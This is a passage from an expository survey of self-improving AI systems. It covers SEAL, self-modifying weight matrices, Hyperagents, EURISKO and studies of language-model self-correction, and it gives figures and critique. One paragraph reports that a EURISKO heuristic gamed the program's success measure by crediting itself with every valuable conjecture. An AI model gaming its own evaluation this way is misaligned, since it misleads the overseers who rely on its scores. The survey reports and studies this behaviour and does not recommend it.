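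A larger run, with all 500 tasks in the same SWE-bench set and 8,000 test attempts, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues also tested the agent on a related set of tasks, leaving out any that appeared in the first set, and the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. The agent therefore improved at software tasks it had not practised, though by less than on the tasks that guided the search.

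Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score counts, that tests can be repeated under identical conditions, and that finding proofs uses no resources. These assumptions remove much of the original difficulty, since Schmidhuber's machine runs only once and every step of its search uses resources. The estimate also differs from the true CMP, because it averages the results of existing descendants instead of predicting how good the best future one will be.

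Other variants, such as the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), also evolve coding agents. But changing the scaffold cannot make up for every weakness in a frozen model. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) had one frozen DeepSeek model rewrite both its scaffold and the strategy for rewriting it, within an outer procedure that it could not change. Progress rose by 39.3 percentage points in a simple game about following instructions and by 15 points in a set of small dungeon tasks, but did not improve in the full dungeon game NetHack, which was far beyond the model. Zhou attributes this to the model's limited ability and to a lack of useful feedback, because an agent that fails at almost everything gets little information about which edits help. Some of the gains in the easier games may have come from scaffolds that partly restored the model's step-by-step reasoning, which Zhou had switched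 off during play.

### Writing one's own training data

Changing a model's weights can give it knowledge that it uses without a reminder. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model writes a "self-edit", a text containing training examples for itself and, in some experiments, training settings.

SEAL has an inner loop that changes the weights and an outer loop that teaches the model to write better self-edits:

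1. The model reads some material, such as a short article, and writes several self-edits.
2. For each self-edit, a standard training procedure fine-tunes a separate copy of the model.
3. Each updated copy answers questions about the article without seeing it.
4. A self-edit earns a reward of 1 if its copy does better than the original model, and 0 otherwise. In the experiments with articles, only the best self-edit in each group earned the reward.
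5. The original model trains on the self-edits that earned a reward, so that it writes more like them.

If the article were about circles, the geometry agent might write, "When C moves to the other arc, the new angle and the old one add up to 180 degrees." Training on that sentence could help the agent calculate 130 degrees from 50 more reliably than training on the article's own wording.

The main experiment used a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The model learned from one article at a time in one version and from 200 together in the other.

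| Text used for training | One article | 200 articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The article alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Article and self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Article and text written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Article and self-edits, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the articles alone did almost nothing. Having the model restate them and draw out their implications helped considerably, even before it had learned to do this well. The outer loop then added 7.3 points for single articles but only 2.8 for 200 articles. With the 7.3-point gain, training text written by a fairly small model worked about as well as text from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. Two rounds of the outer loop were enough to reach this level, and further rounds brought diminishing returns.

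In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights learned to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. In each self-edit, the model chose from options that people had written. It could rotate or flip the examples to make more of them, and could set how fast and how long to train. The success rate was 20% before the outer loop and 72.5% after it, while the best settings designed by people reached 100%. The test used only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to configure its own training, but not that this works for puzzles in general.

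Weight changes also cause catastrophic forgetting, which saved notes do not. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one article after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. The outer loop did not reward the model for keeping what it already knew. SEAL is also slow, because testing a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 articles and five self-edits for each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another. Like the geometry agent, SEAL depends on an answer key, because every article needs questions with known answers.

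A self-edit's usefulness also depends on the model's current weights. Text that helped an earlier version of the model may not help a later version that has already learned the material, so the researchers collected new self-edits and rewards from the current model instead of reusing old ones.

### Networks that rewrite their own learning rule

In SEAL, the model chooses the text it trains on, but people designed the procedure that turns that text into new weights. In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) built a network layer that changes its own weights while it runs, based on an idea Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s.

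The layer is a grid of weights, *W*. For each input, *W* produces an output and also three things that control its next change: a key *k*, a query *q* and a learning rate β. The layer looks up the value it currently associates with the key, *v*_old, and the value it associates with the query, *v*_new. It then moves the first towards the second:

new *W* = *W* + σ(β) (*v*_new − *v*_old) ⊗ φ(*k*)

The function σ turns the learning rate into a number between 0 and 1, φ rescales the key, and ⊗ spreads the change over the weights that respond to that key. In a simplified case with single numbers, if the old value is 2, the new value is 6 and the rate is 0.25, the stored value moves a quarter of the way from 2 to 6 and becomes 3. Since *W* produces the key, the query and the rate, each change to *W* can also affect how it changes next.

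Ordinary training sets only the starting weights. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which uses such layers to learn new tasks in sequence, describes these weights as encoding a "seed self-modification algorithm". The network controls what it changes and by how much, but it cannot create an entirely different kind of update because the form of the update is fixed.

Irie and colleagues compared their network with DeltaNet, a similar network in which a separate set of fixed weights directs the changes. On a standard test of recognising photographs, the self-modifying network scored 61.4% and DeltaNet 62.7% when given five examples of each category, and both scored 47.0% when given one. The self-modifying network did better when the task switched partway through from handwritten characters to photographs, classifying 53.3% of the photographs correctly, against 50.4% for DeltaNet.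 This benefit is modest, even though the ability to change one's way of learning should help most when the task changes. In these image tests, the changes applied only to the current sequence of images, so they were much less lasting than a saved change to a model's weights.

A language model can also work on learning rules from the outside, by writing code. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) used AI to search a larger space of learning algorithms than researchers could explore by hand. The search changes the system that runs it only if someone uses the result to train that system or its successor.

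### What these systems can observe

The Gödel machine can, in principle, read almost everything about itself, but the language-model agents named after it read much less. A parent agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine works from its test logs and source code, and the initial agent in *Hyperagents* receives its code, earlier results and the number of rounds left. Neither reads the activations of the language model inside it. Wang and colleagues say the Huxley-Gödel Machine treats the model's weights as "fixed hardware".

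SEAL changes a model's weights without showing them to the model. The prompt contains only the article because, as Zweiger and colleagues note, including the weights is infeasible. Even at one token per weight, the Qwen model's description of itself would be 7 billion tokens long. The model instead learns which texts tend to improve it. The self-referential matrix uses its own weights to compute each change, but it produces no description of them that could help it diagnose a fault.

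Even if the geometry agent's logs did not show how it lost the second configuration, the agent could still try a remedy, such as making several attempts from different starting figures, and keep that remedy if the score rose.

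## Whether self-made improvements carry over to other domains

Premise 5 is that the changes an agent makes to itself also help in domains other than the one that prompted them. The geometry agent may keep a remedy because its geometry score rose, but a higher geometry score is weak evidence of how the remedy affects other domains.

Suppose an agent working on geometry has learned to list every configuration before calculating. If this helps with circle problems it has never seen, the improvement has carried over to new tasks in the same domain. If it also leads the agent to test a sorting routine on an empty list, it has carried over to a new domain. If the method of reviewing failures that the agent developed on geometry helps it improve faster at chemistry, the skill of improving has carried over.

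Researchers need separate tests for whether an agent's improvements help on new tasks in the same domain, whether they help in a new domain, and whether the agent's skill at improving itself carries over. To test new tasks in the same domain, researchers hold back some tasks until the search for improvements is over. The Huxley-Gödel Machine passed a test like this on software tasks it had not practised. This isn't transfer in the strict sense, but an agent that failed would only have fitted itself to its practice tasks. To test performance in a new domain, researchers score the finished agent there before it learns anything. To test the skill of improving, they let the agent work in the new domain for a while and measure how much better it gets. An agent could score zero in chemistry at first and still improve quickly because it keeps a record of which changes helped.

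### The case against fixed learning loops

Liu and van der Schaar argue that general self-improvement needs intrinsic metacognition, in which the agent itself makes the decisions that shape its learning. Their argument has five steps:

1. As agents improve, they meet new domains and new mixtures of tasks.
2. In most current systems, people decide in advance what the agent practises, how it learns from practice and what counts as success.
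3. Those decisions contain assumptions about the domain. STaR, which trains a model on reasoning that led to correct answers, needs problems with known answers, and the same method may fail to teach a robot fine motor skills. When the domain changes, people have to redesign the loop.
4. The decisions also contain assumptions about the agent. An athlete who is new to a sport improves through simple corrections, but later needs subtler ones. Similarly, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that fixed self-improvement loops become less effective as a model's ability to solve tasks outgrows its ability to check its own answers.
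5. An agent that evaluates its own learning could change the loop when it stopped working. Since it would be judging its progress and not the subject matter, the same process could in principle serve in any domain.

Steps 3 and 4 support the claim that something has to revise the loop from time to time, but they don't establish that the agent must do it. People could keep revising the loop, though Liu and van der Schaar object that this is slow and hard to scale. A fixed loop could also be general enough to need little revision. For instance, making random edits and keeping those that raise a score works to some extent wherever there is a score. Step 5 also requires, as the paper acknowledges, that the agent be able to measure its progress in the new domain. Often the agent no longer has such a measure when the domain changes.

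Liu and van der Schaar's evidence consists of case studies of STaR, the Minecraft agent Voyager, and Generative Agents. Generative Agents is a 2023 simulation in which artificial characters go about daily life and sometimes reflect on their experiences, which changes what they plan to do next. Liu and van der Schaar observe that systems with more control over their own learning made more sustained progress, especially in the variety and novelty of what they could do, but call these observations preliminary. Comparing the three systems can't isolate the effect of metacognition, because they had different purposes and worked in different domains, and Generative Agents was not built to get better at solving problems.

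A more direct proposal is to give an agent an unfamiliar task and measure how efficiently it learns. The *Hyperagents* experiments include a test of this kind.

### Putting both agents in one program

The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself by getting better at programming. Zhang and colleagues point out that this would not work for poetry, since an agent that wrote better poems would not necessarily be better at editing its own code.

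Zhang and colleagues' solution is the hyperagent, a single Python program containing a task agent and a meta agent that can edit any part of the program, including its own code. They placed hyperagents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop, with a frozen language model and fixed rules for scoring agents and choosing parents.

The experiments started with a very simple program. The task agent made one call to a language model and returned the reply. The meta agent gave its own model one instruction, which was to modify any part of the codebase. In every experiment except the coding one, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote all the edits.

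The main experiment covered two domains in the same run. In paper review, the agent read an AI research paper and predicted whether a leading conference had accepted it. In robot reward design, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. This tests transfer to a new task within the same domain, and it is demanding because a reward for walking doesn't train a robot to jump.

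The researchers ran each method five times for 100 rounds. The table gives the median scores on the held-back tasks, with 95% confidence intervals where available. A paper review score of 0.710 means the agent predicted 71% of decisions correctly.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
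| Hyperagents with the original meta agent making every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, designed for coding | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agent learned about judging papers. The starting agent scored zero on 100 yes-or-no decisions because it didn't give its answers in the required format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. At one point in a run, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so about half the papers in that set had been accepted. Fixing the format and then guessing would therefore bring the score to about 0.5, which makes the remaining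 gain of about 0.2 more informative.

The same problem affects the comparison with the original meta agent. That agent's median of 0.0 means that in at least three of the five runs, it never got the task agent to answer in the right format. In robot design, where the starting agent sometimes produced a usable reward, the original meta agent achieved about half the full system's gain (0.153 of 0.312). Improving the meta agent clearly helped in both domains, but part of the benefit came from learning to notice a basic fault.

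The hardest comparison for hyperagents is with the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine, whose instructions Zhang and colleagues rewrote to cover the new tasks and to show the model the results and logs. Hyperagents had higher medians in both domains, but neither difference was statistically significant. With five runs per method, the test they used can give a p-value below the usual 5% threshold only if one method scores higher in all five paired comparisons, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equal. But hyperagents nearly always designed rewards that made the robot jump, while the customised system often designed rewards that only made it stand as tall as it could.

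Hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full Polyglot coding benchmark, most of which they had not practised on. Their gain was about as large as the original Darwin Gödel Machine's, and they made it without instructions designed for programming.

### Measuring the skill of improving

To test whether the skill of improving carries over, Zhang and colleagues needed a measure that separates it from skill at the tasks. Their measure, improvement@*k* or imp@*k*, starts with a meta agent *M* and a task agent *A*. *M* may produce up to *k* new task agents, starting from *A* and building on its own earlier attempts:

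imp@*k* = score of the best new task agent − score of *A*

The system picks the best agent using one set of tasks and takes the scores from another. The meta agent *M* stays fixed so that the measure doesn't include anything *M* learns during the test. If a chemistry agent scored 0.20 and the best of 50 new versions scored 0.45, *M*'s imp@50 would be 0.25.

The new domain, which had played no part in the earlier runs, was grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The agent received a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines, and had to award 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score was the share of its grades that matched those of human experts.

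The researchers transferred one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs. They chose the one whose descendants had improved on it most on average, giving less weight to improvements that took more generations. A child's improvement over the agent counted for 60% of its size, a grandchild's for 36%, and so on. If an agent scored 0.40, its two children 0.50 and 0.60, and its only grandchild 0.70, its rating would be (0.06 + 0.12 + 0.108) ÷ 3, or 0.096. Like the clade estimate in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, this method favours agents whose descendants improve over agents that only score well themselves.

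The transferred agents scored 0.0 when they first attempted the grading, so their skill at the old tasks did not directly help. But after 50 rounds, their meta agents had produced graders that scored 0.630. The researchers then repeated the test, transferring only the task agent or only the meta agent and using the original version of the other.

| What was transferred | Lowest imp@50 in five runs | Median | Highest |
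|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.13 |
| The task agent | 0.00 | 0.100 | 0.56 |
| The meta agent | 0.55 | 0.620 | 0.66 |
| Both agents | 0.54 | 0.630 | 0.63 |

This is strong evidence that the benefit came from the meta agent. Even the worst run with a transferred meta agent (0.54) did far better than the best run with neither part (0.13). Agents from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same domain (imp@50 of 0.0). Zhang and colleagues conclude that those agents' earlier success depended on the customisation.

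The size of the benefit is harder to interpret, because the starting grader also failed to use the required format. Notes in one of the later graders estimated that the two most common grades each applied to about 35% of solutions, so always giving one of those grades would score about 0.35. The transferred meta agents scored well above this, and close to the 0.670 of ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader. But the new domain was not very different from the old ones. In both paper review and mathematics grading, the agent judges a document and chooses from a short list of verdicts, and in both the first obstacle was the format.

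Another experiment avoided the format problem by starting from ProofAutoGrader, which already worked. After 200 rounds with a transferred meta agent, the best version scored 0.700. On the full set of grading tasks, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601, mainly because the new grader recognised more partly or almost correct solutions, though it recognised fully correct ones slightly less often. The improvement is modest, and this result alone doesn't show how much of it a fresh meta agent could have achieved in the same number of rounds.

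The transferred agents' head start also mattered less over time. When hyperagents could keep editing their meta agents for 200 rounds, those that started with transferred agents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, which was not a significant difference. A hyperagent starting from scratch could apparently learn most of what it needed within the new domain, so the clearest benefit of transfer was speed. However, the researchers measured speed in rounds, and an improved agent may call the language model more often in each round, so transfer may not save computation.

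### What the meta agents learned

Zhang and colleagues searched the evolved code for features that might explain the transfer, and they emphasise two, the first of which is performance tracking. One hyperagent wrote a tool that stored every agent's score and subtracted the average of five earlier scores from the average of the latest five. The difference measures learning progress, like similar measures in research on curiosity, although the researchers had not asked for it.

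The other feature is persistent memory, in which the agent stores conclusions as well as scores. In one run, the agent noted that the reviewer from generation 55 was 63% accurate but rejected too many good papers, while the one from generation 64 was more balanced but only 61% accurate. An attempt to correct the harshness went too far, and the generation 66 reviewer accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%. The meta agent identified the phrases that had probably made the reviewer lenient and planned a new version with explicit reasons for rejection.

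Some meta agents also learned to check whether one answer dominated the predictions, and to make bolder changes when many rounds remained. All these features apply to almost any task with a score, whereas much of what the task agents learned is specific to their domain. For example, a list of the variables the simulator would accept led to a major advance in robot design, but it is useless for grading mathematics. This probably explains why transferring the task agent alone helped so little.

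The experiment shows that the meta agent mattered, but it included no separate tests without the memory or without the performance tracker, so linking the transfer to particular features is still an interpretation. The self-observation was also limited to code, scores and notes.

### EURISKO and the limits of editing heuristics

Douglas Lenat had tried to develop a general skill of improving more than forty years earlier. His 1976 program AM looked for new mathematical concepts by editing the definitions of old ones. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which edits to try and to judge which results were interesting. AM did well at first and then stalled, apparently because it couldn't find new heuristics for the areas of mathematics it had reached.

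Lenat designed EURISKO to remove that limit. His paper *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that treated heuristics like any other concept, so heuristics could examine and rewrite heuristics. As in a hyperagent, the rules for making improvements could themselves be improved.

EURISKO once tried to generalise a successful heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in the test for when it might apply. The new version passed this test much more often but was not useful any more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It followed each rule only with some probability, tracked the results, and eventually kept two, one of which was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

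Lenat applied EURISKO to eight domains, including set theory, programming, the design of three-dimensional computer chips, and heuristics themselves. Its best-known success was in a war game where each player had a trillion credits to spend on a futuristic fleet. Most players in the 1981 US tournament entered about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO won with 96 ships, most of them small, slow and heavily armoured. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of the old designs illegal or useless. But most of EURISKO's general design rules carried over to the new version of the game, such as choosing values that were nearly but not quite extreme, and it won again with a fleet of mainly fast, unarmoured ships.

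Lenat went through EURISKO's results about every 12 hours of running time, removing heuristics that seemed wrong and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40%.

The evidence for transfer between domains is weaker. People had to set up each domain, and for the fleet game Lenat's team entered 146 concepts by hand. Much of what transferred consisted of general rules that Lenat had supplied and EURISKO made more specific. For example, EURISKO started with a rule to replace any function with one that did the same job but used fewer computing resources. In programming, it turned this into advice to use a particular fast test of equality where possible. General strategies based on chess and bridge also helped it to play Go, though never very well. In mathematics, it found some useful heuristics but no powerful new ones specific to set theory or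 number theory.

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) attributes this pattern to how the programs represented concepts. According to Lenat's own paper, AM stored each mathematical concept as a short Lisp program. The definition of a set of sets, for instance, checked that something was a set and that each of its members was a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gave a new concept that also made sense. Because Lisp is so close to mathematics, small edits often produced meaningful ideas. But as AM progressed, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and random edits to code that long rarely produce anything useful.

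When Lenat first let heuristics edit one another, the results were terrible because many heuristics had a condition or an action more than a page long. Lenat solved this by dividing each heuristic into many small labelled parts, such as one for conjectures to record and another for messages to print. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, edits began to succeed. His program EURISKO also learned to add new kinds of part, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

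On this account, EURISKO's skill at making improvements extended only to formats in which small edits were meaningful, and people had built most of those formats. Lenat reports that edits to the program's own control code "always resulted in bugs". One heuristic also exploited the program's measure of success, earning nearly the highest possible rating by listing itself as a discoverer of every valuable conjecture. Lenat had to put some of the code beyond the program's reach.

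Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that the seeming promise of Lenat's program AM "was not borne out", though he noted that AI researchers rarely went back to explain a program's problems as Lenat had. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run the follow-up studies needed to understand why it succeeded and failed. The transfer test in *Hyperagents*, which swaps one part at a time, is closer to the kind of study he wanted.

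### Broad training as a rival explanation

Hyperagents can edit long programs without breaking them because a language model writes the edits. The model has learned from a vast amount of text and code what an edit is likely to do, whereas EURISKO depended on a format in which even crude edits often made sense. An alternative explanation of why some AI systems generalise is therefore that they have learned from broad data at large scale, with self-inspection contributing little.

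On this explanation, a model that learns to predict text on many subjects can reduce its errors by learning patterns that recur across them. Checking every case, for example, is useful in proofs, software tests and legal arguments. A single internal pattern for all three takes up less of the model's capacity than three separate ones, and a larger model has room for more such patterns. The training procedure stays the same, and the model never has to examine its own reasoning. If the geometry agent applied its case checks to a sorting routine, this might be because its model had already connected the two during training.

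Two observations by Liu and van der Schaar give some support to the idea that breadth of data matters, though neither is a controlled test of it. The first is that older agents, which relied on handwritten rules or reinforcement learning, struggled to generalise across environments, while language-model agents are more adaptable. They credit this adaptability to the knowledge and common sense that the models acquired in large-scale training. The second is that further training on a narrow range of tasks typically produces specialists.

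Large-scale training poses a difficulty for the argument against fixed loops, because it is itself a fixed loop that people designed, yet it has produced agents that adapt to many domains. One reply could be that it works only because people collected data from all those domains beforehand, and that an agent which must keep learning in new domains cannot rely on this. That reply reasonably limits the claim about fixed loops to learning beyond the original data, but the case studies don't test this narrower claim.

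Apparent transfer to a new domain may partly reflect what the language models learned in training. Mathematics grading was new to the hyperagents' archive, but the models had probably already seen grading guidelines, performance logs and checklists. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Every run soon produced a variant of the same well-known search method, which suggests that the model was at least partly recalling good ideas from its training.

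Broad training can't fully explain the transfer result, because the same language models were available in all four conditions and achieved almost nothing in 50 rounds without the transferred meta agent. The evolved code must have helped the models use what they knew. But the original meta agent's instruction was so bare that a few sentences advising it to read the results before editing, check the output format, and keep notes on what worked might have done the same.

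Researchers could test this by giving that advice to a fresh meta agent and measuring its imp@50 on mathematics grading. A score near 0.62 would mean the meta agents had rediscovered good practice that a person could have written down at the start. A much lower score would be better evidence that they had learned something about improvement that is harder to supply by hand. Repeating both tests with a model trained on narrower data would show how much the result depends on what the model already knew.

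## Whether improvement needs self-knowledge or only outside tests

The meta agents in *Hyperagents* learned to keep notes on what had worked, but a score still determined which of their edits were kept. Natural selection has no such notes. Organisms vary at random, and those better suited to their surroundings leave more offspring, which over many generations produces eyes and wings in animals that understand nothing about their own design. Random edits selected by score can improve a program in a similar way, so improvement doesn't strictly require self-inspection, though self-inspection might make it faster.

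### How a diagnosis saves trials

Suppose one edit in 200 to the geometry agent's instructions would stop it skipping cases. If the agent tests random edits, it will need 200 on average to find one that works. If it first correctly works out that the fault lies in how it sets up the figure, it can edit only that step, where one edit in 10 works, and will need 10 on average. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace of about 80 rounds in two weeks, with one edit per round, 200 edits would take five weeks and 10 would take less than two days. With a budget of 24 edits, the agent would have an 11% chance of success without the diagnosis and a 92% chance with it.

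A wrong diagnosis can be worse than editing at random. If the agent blames the way it reads diagrams, and no edit to that step would help, it can test edits forever without fixing the fault, while random editing would eventually find a useful edit. The agent needs a rule for abandoning a diagnosis. Suppose it goes back to random edits after 30 failures. A wrong diagnosis then raises the average number of edits from 200 to 230, while a correct one lowers it to about 18. The average is 18 rather than 10 because the agent will sometimes give up on a correct diagnosis too early. With these numbers, diagnosis saves time if it is right more than about one time in seven.

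That requirement is easy to meet, but only if there is a test that exposes the wrong diagnoses. The diagnosis also doesn't have to come from introspection, since a second model could make it from the agent's logs.

### Comparing one failure with another

*Mendel Gödel Machine* gives a mathematical version of this argument. In its model, an agent has 100 components, each either sound or faulty, and every task relies on 5 of them. If one faulty component makes the agent fail a task, picking one of the task's 5 components at random has a 20% chance of finding it. If the same component makes the agent fail a second task, it must be among the components that both tasks use. The two tasks share only about 1.16 components on average, so a random pick from these finds the faulty one at least 86% of the time.

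The paper acknowledges that the calculation assumes the two failures share a cause. If they don't, the components that the tasks have in common may all be sound, and the agent will look for the fault in the wrong place.

The system extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which bases each edit on the log of a single failure, by adding two kinds of edit. One compares an agent's logs from two tasks to find a shared weakness. The other compares the logs of two agents from different branches of the archive that attempted the same task. In one case, an agent had learned to treat a task's tests as a strict specification and match the expected names and error messages exactly, so it solved a chess exercise that an agent from another branch had failed. After an edit based on comparing their logs, the failing agent's offspring also solved the exercise.

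The researchers ran the system on about 60 Polyglot programming exercises, with a frozen Qwen model, 200 test attempts and 24 edits. They also removed each kind of comparison in turn.

| Evidence available for edits | Score of the chosen agent |
|---|---|
| Starting agent, no edits | 50.8% |
| Single failures only (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 77.9% |
| Single failures and comparisons between tasks | 74.6% |
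| Single failures and comparisons between agents | 79.7% |
| All three | 93.2% |

The full system did much better than the Huxley-Gödel Machine on the same budget. But adding just one kind of comparison made little difference, and the fall from 77.9% to 74.6% is only two exercises. The two kinds may work well only together, or the full system may have been lucky, since each result appears to come from a single run. The final agent solved 210 of the 225 exercises in the complete benchmark, which confirms that the agent is good but not that the method would reliably produce another like it. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the full system led by only three tasks (78.3% against 73.3%).

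The paper also argues that good diagnosis depends more on general reasoning than on coding skill. When the researchers switched to a larger Qwen model that specialises in coding but reasons less well, the full system reached only 41.7% on the SWE-bench tasks. However, most of the difference in final scores existed before either system diagnosed anything, because the coding model started at 33.3% and the original model at 68.3%. Their gains were similar, at 8.4 and 10 points.

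All the evidence for these edits came from logs and test results, and one kind of comparison used a different agent's log. The results are some evidence that diagnosis is useful, but they don't show that a system has to observe its own internal states to diagnose a problem.

### Naming the skill a problem needs

A system might also inspect its reasoning by identifying the skills it uses. In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to name the skill needed for each of 7,500 competition maths problems. It produced about 5,000 names, which it merged into 117 broader skills. For each new problem, GPT-4 chose a skill from this list and received solved examples that used it before answering.

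GPT-4 solved 53.9% of the new problems this way, compared with 42.2% when given a standard set of examples. Examples from the same broad topic, such as algebra or geometry, are a fairer comparison and gave 50.3%, so the finer skill labels added about 3.6 points. On easier school maths problems, the labels raised the score from 92.9% with random examples to 94.3%.

Didolkar and colleagues describe the labels as metacognitive knowledge, meaning the model's knowledge of its own reasoning. But GPT-4's labels and examples also helped a weaker model, Mixtral, which scored 28.4% with them and 26.1% with examples chosen by topic. This suggests that the labels mainly describe the problems rather than GPT-4's own reasoning.

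Identifying the skill a problem needs is also different from assessing whether one has it. GPT-4 might label the circle problem "circle theorems", a skill the geometry agent already has. The method allows only one label per problem, so it could easily miss the need to check for other configurations. Didolkar and colleagues found failures of this kind, including one in which GPT-4 used the right counting method but got the number of diagonals in a hexagon wrong.

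### Correcting answers without a test

A more direct test of self-inspection is whether a model can improve its answers by reviewing them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again. Earlier studies had reported large gains from similar procedures, but some had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues tested the procedure with and without using the correct answers in this way.

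| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews without help | When the answer key decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

When the models reviewed their answers without the answer key, every score fell. Llama 2's score on school maths fell even further, from 62% to 36.5%. The gains with the key also overstate the models' ability to correct themselves, especially on the common-sense questions. These are multiple choice, so learning that an answer is wrong rules out one option.

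Simple arithmetic explains why reviewing can do harm. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that a review fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

(1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*

If a model initially answers 90% of questions correctly, a review that fixes 30% of its wrong answers gains 3 percentage points. If the review also spoils 5% of the right answers, it loses 4.5 points, for a net loss of 1.5. To improve accuracy at this level, a review must be more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and the required ratio rises with the model's initial accuracy.

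*MatSciBench* (2025) found this pattern in materials science. Across five models, reviews made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, where the models had more right answers to lose, and by 1.1% on hard ones.

Some of the earlier successes also had simpler explanations. In one study of writing sentences that had to include certain words, the review instructions were more informative than the original ones. When Huang and colleagues wrote clearer instructions for the first attempt, the model scored 81.8% on that attempt, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. Other researchers had improved answers by having several copies of a model debate one another. The benefit apparently came from having more answers rather than from the criticism, since a debate that used nine responses scored 83.0% on school maths, while taking the most common of nine independent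 answers scored 88.2%.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023), the models' main difficulty was finding mistakes, but they could correct a mistake once they knew its location. Models also have no obvious advantage in inspecting their own work. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B recognised flaws in its own reasoning 17.3% of the time, compared with 44.1% for another model's reasoning. This may be partly a selection effect, because QwQ had failed all the problems behind its own flawed reasoning but might have been able to solve some of those the other model had failed.

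### What has changed with newer models

Self-correction works better in more recent models. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested it on several kinds of task, again without outside feedback. The clearest contrast was between logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. In the puzzles, the model had to find a combination of true and false values that satisfied every condition on a list.

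| Model | Logic puzzles: first answer | After review | Expert exam: first answer | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 on puzzles, 2.5 on exam) | 97.0% | 100% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

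The puzzles are hard to solve, but checking an answer only requires going through the question's conditions one at a time. Reviews changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of puzzles. The expert exam provides no such check, and there Gemini Pro corrected a wrong answer on 10.6% of questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 9.3%.

Stav and colleagues did not compare reviewing with voting among the same number of independent answers, so some of the gains may come from having another attempt. They also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 revised far too readily in the word game Codenames. It changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

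Gemini Pro's gains may be small because of the kind of mistakes that strong models still make. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li showing that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models do, because the errors that remain in stronger models are deeper.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can also correct mistakes along the way. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by planting errors in the working. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, backtracked and recovered in 42.7% of cases on one maths test and 81.9% on another. In a further 20.1% and 10.8% of cases, respectively, it reached the right answer without correcting the error in writing. Models from another family, R1, recovered without a written correction in 55% to 78% of cases on the first test.

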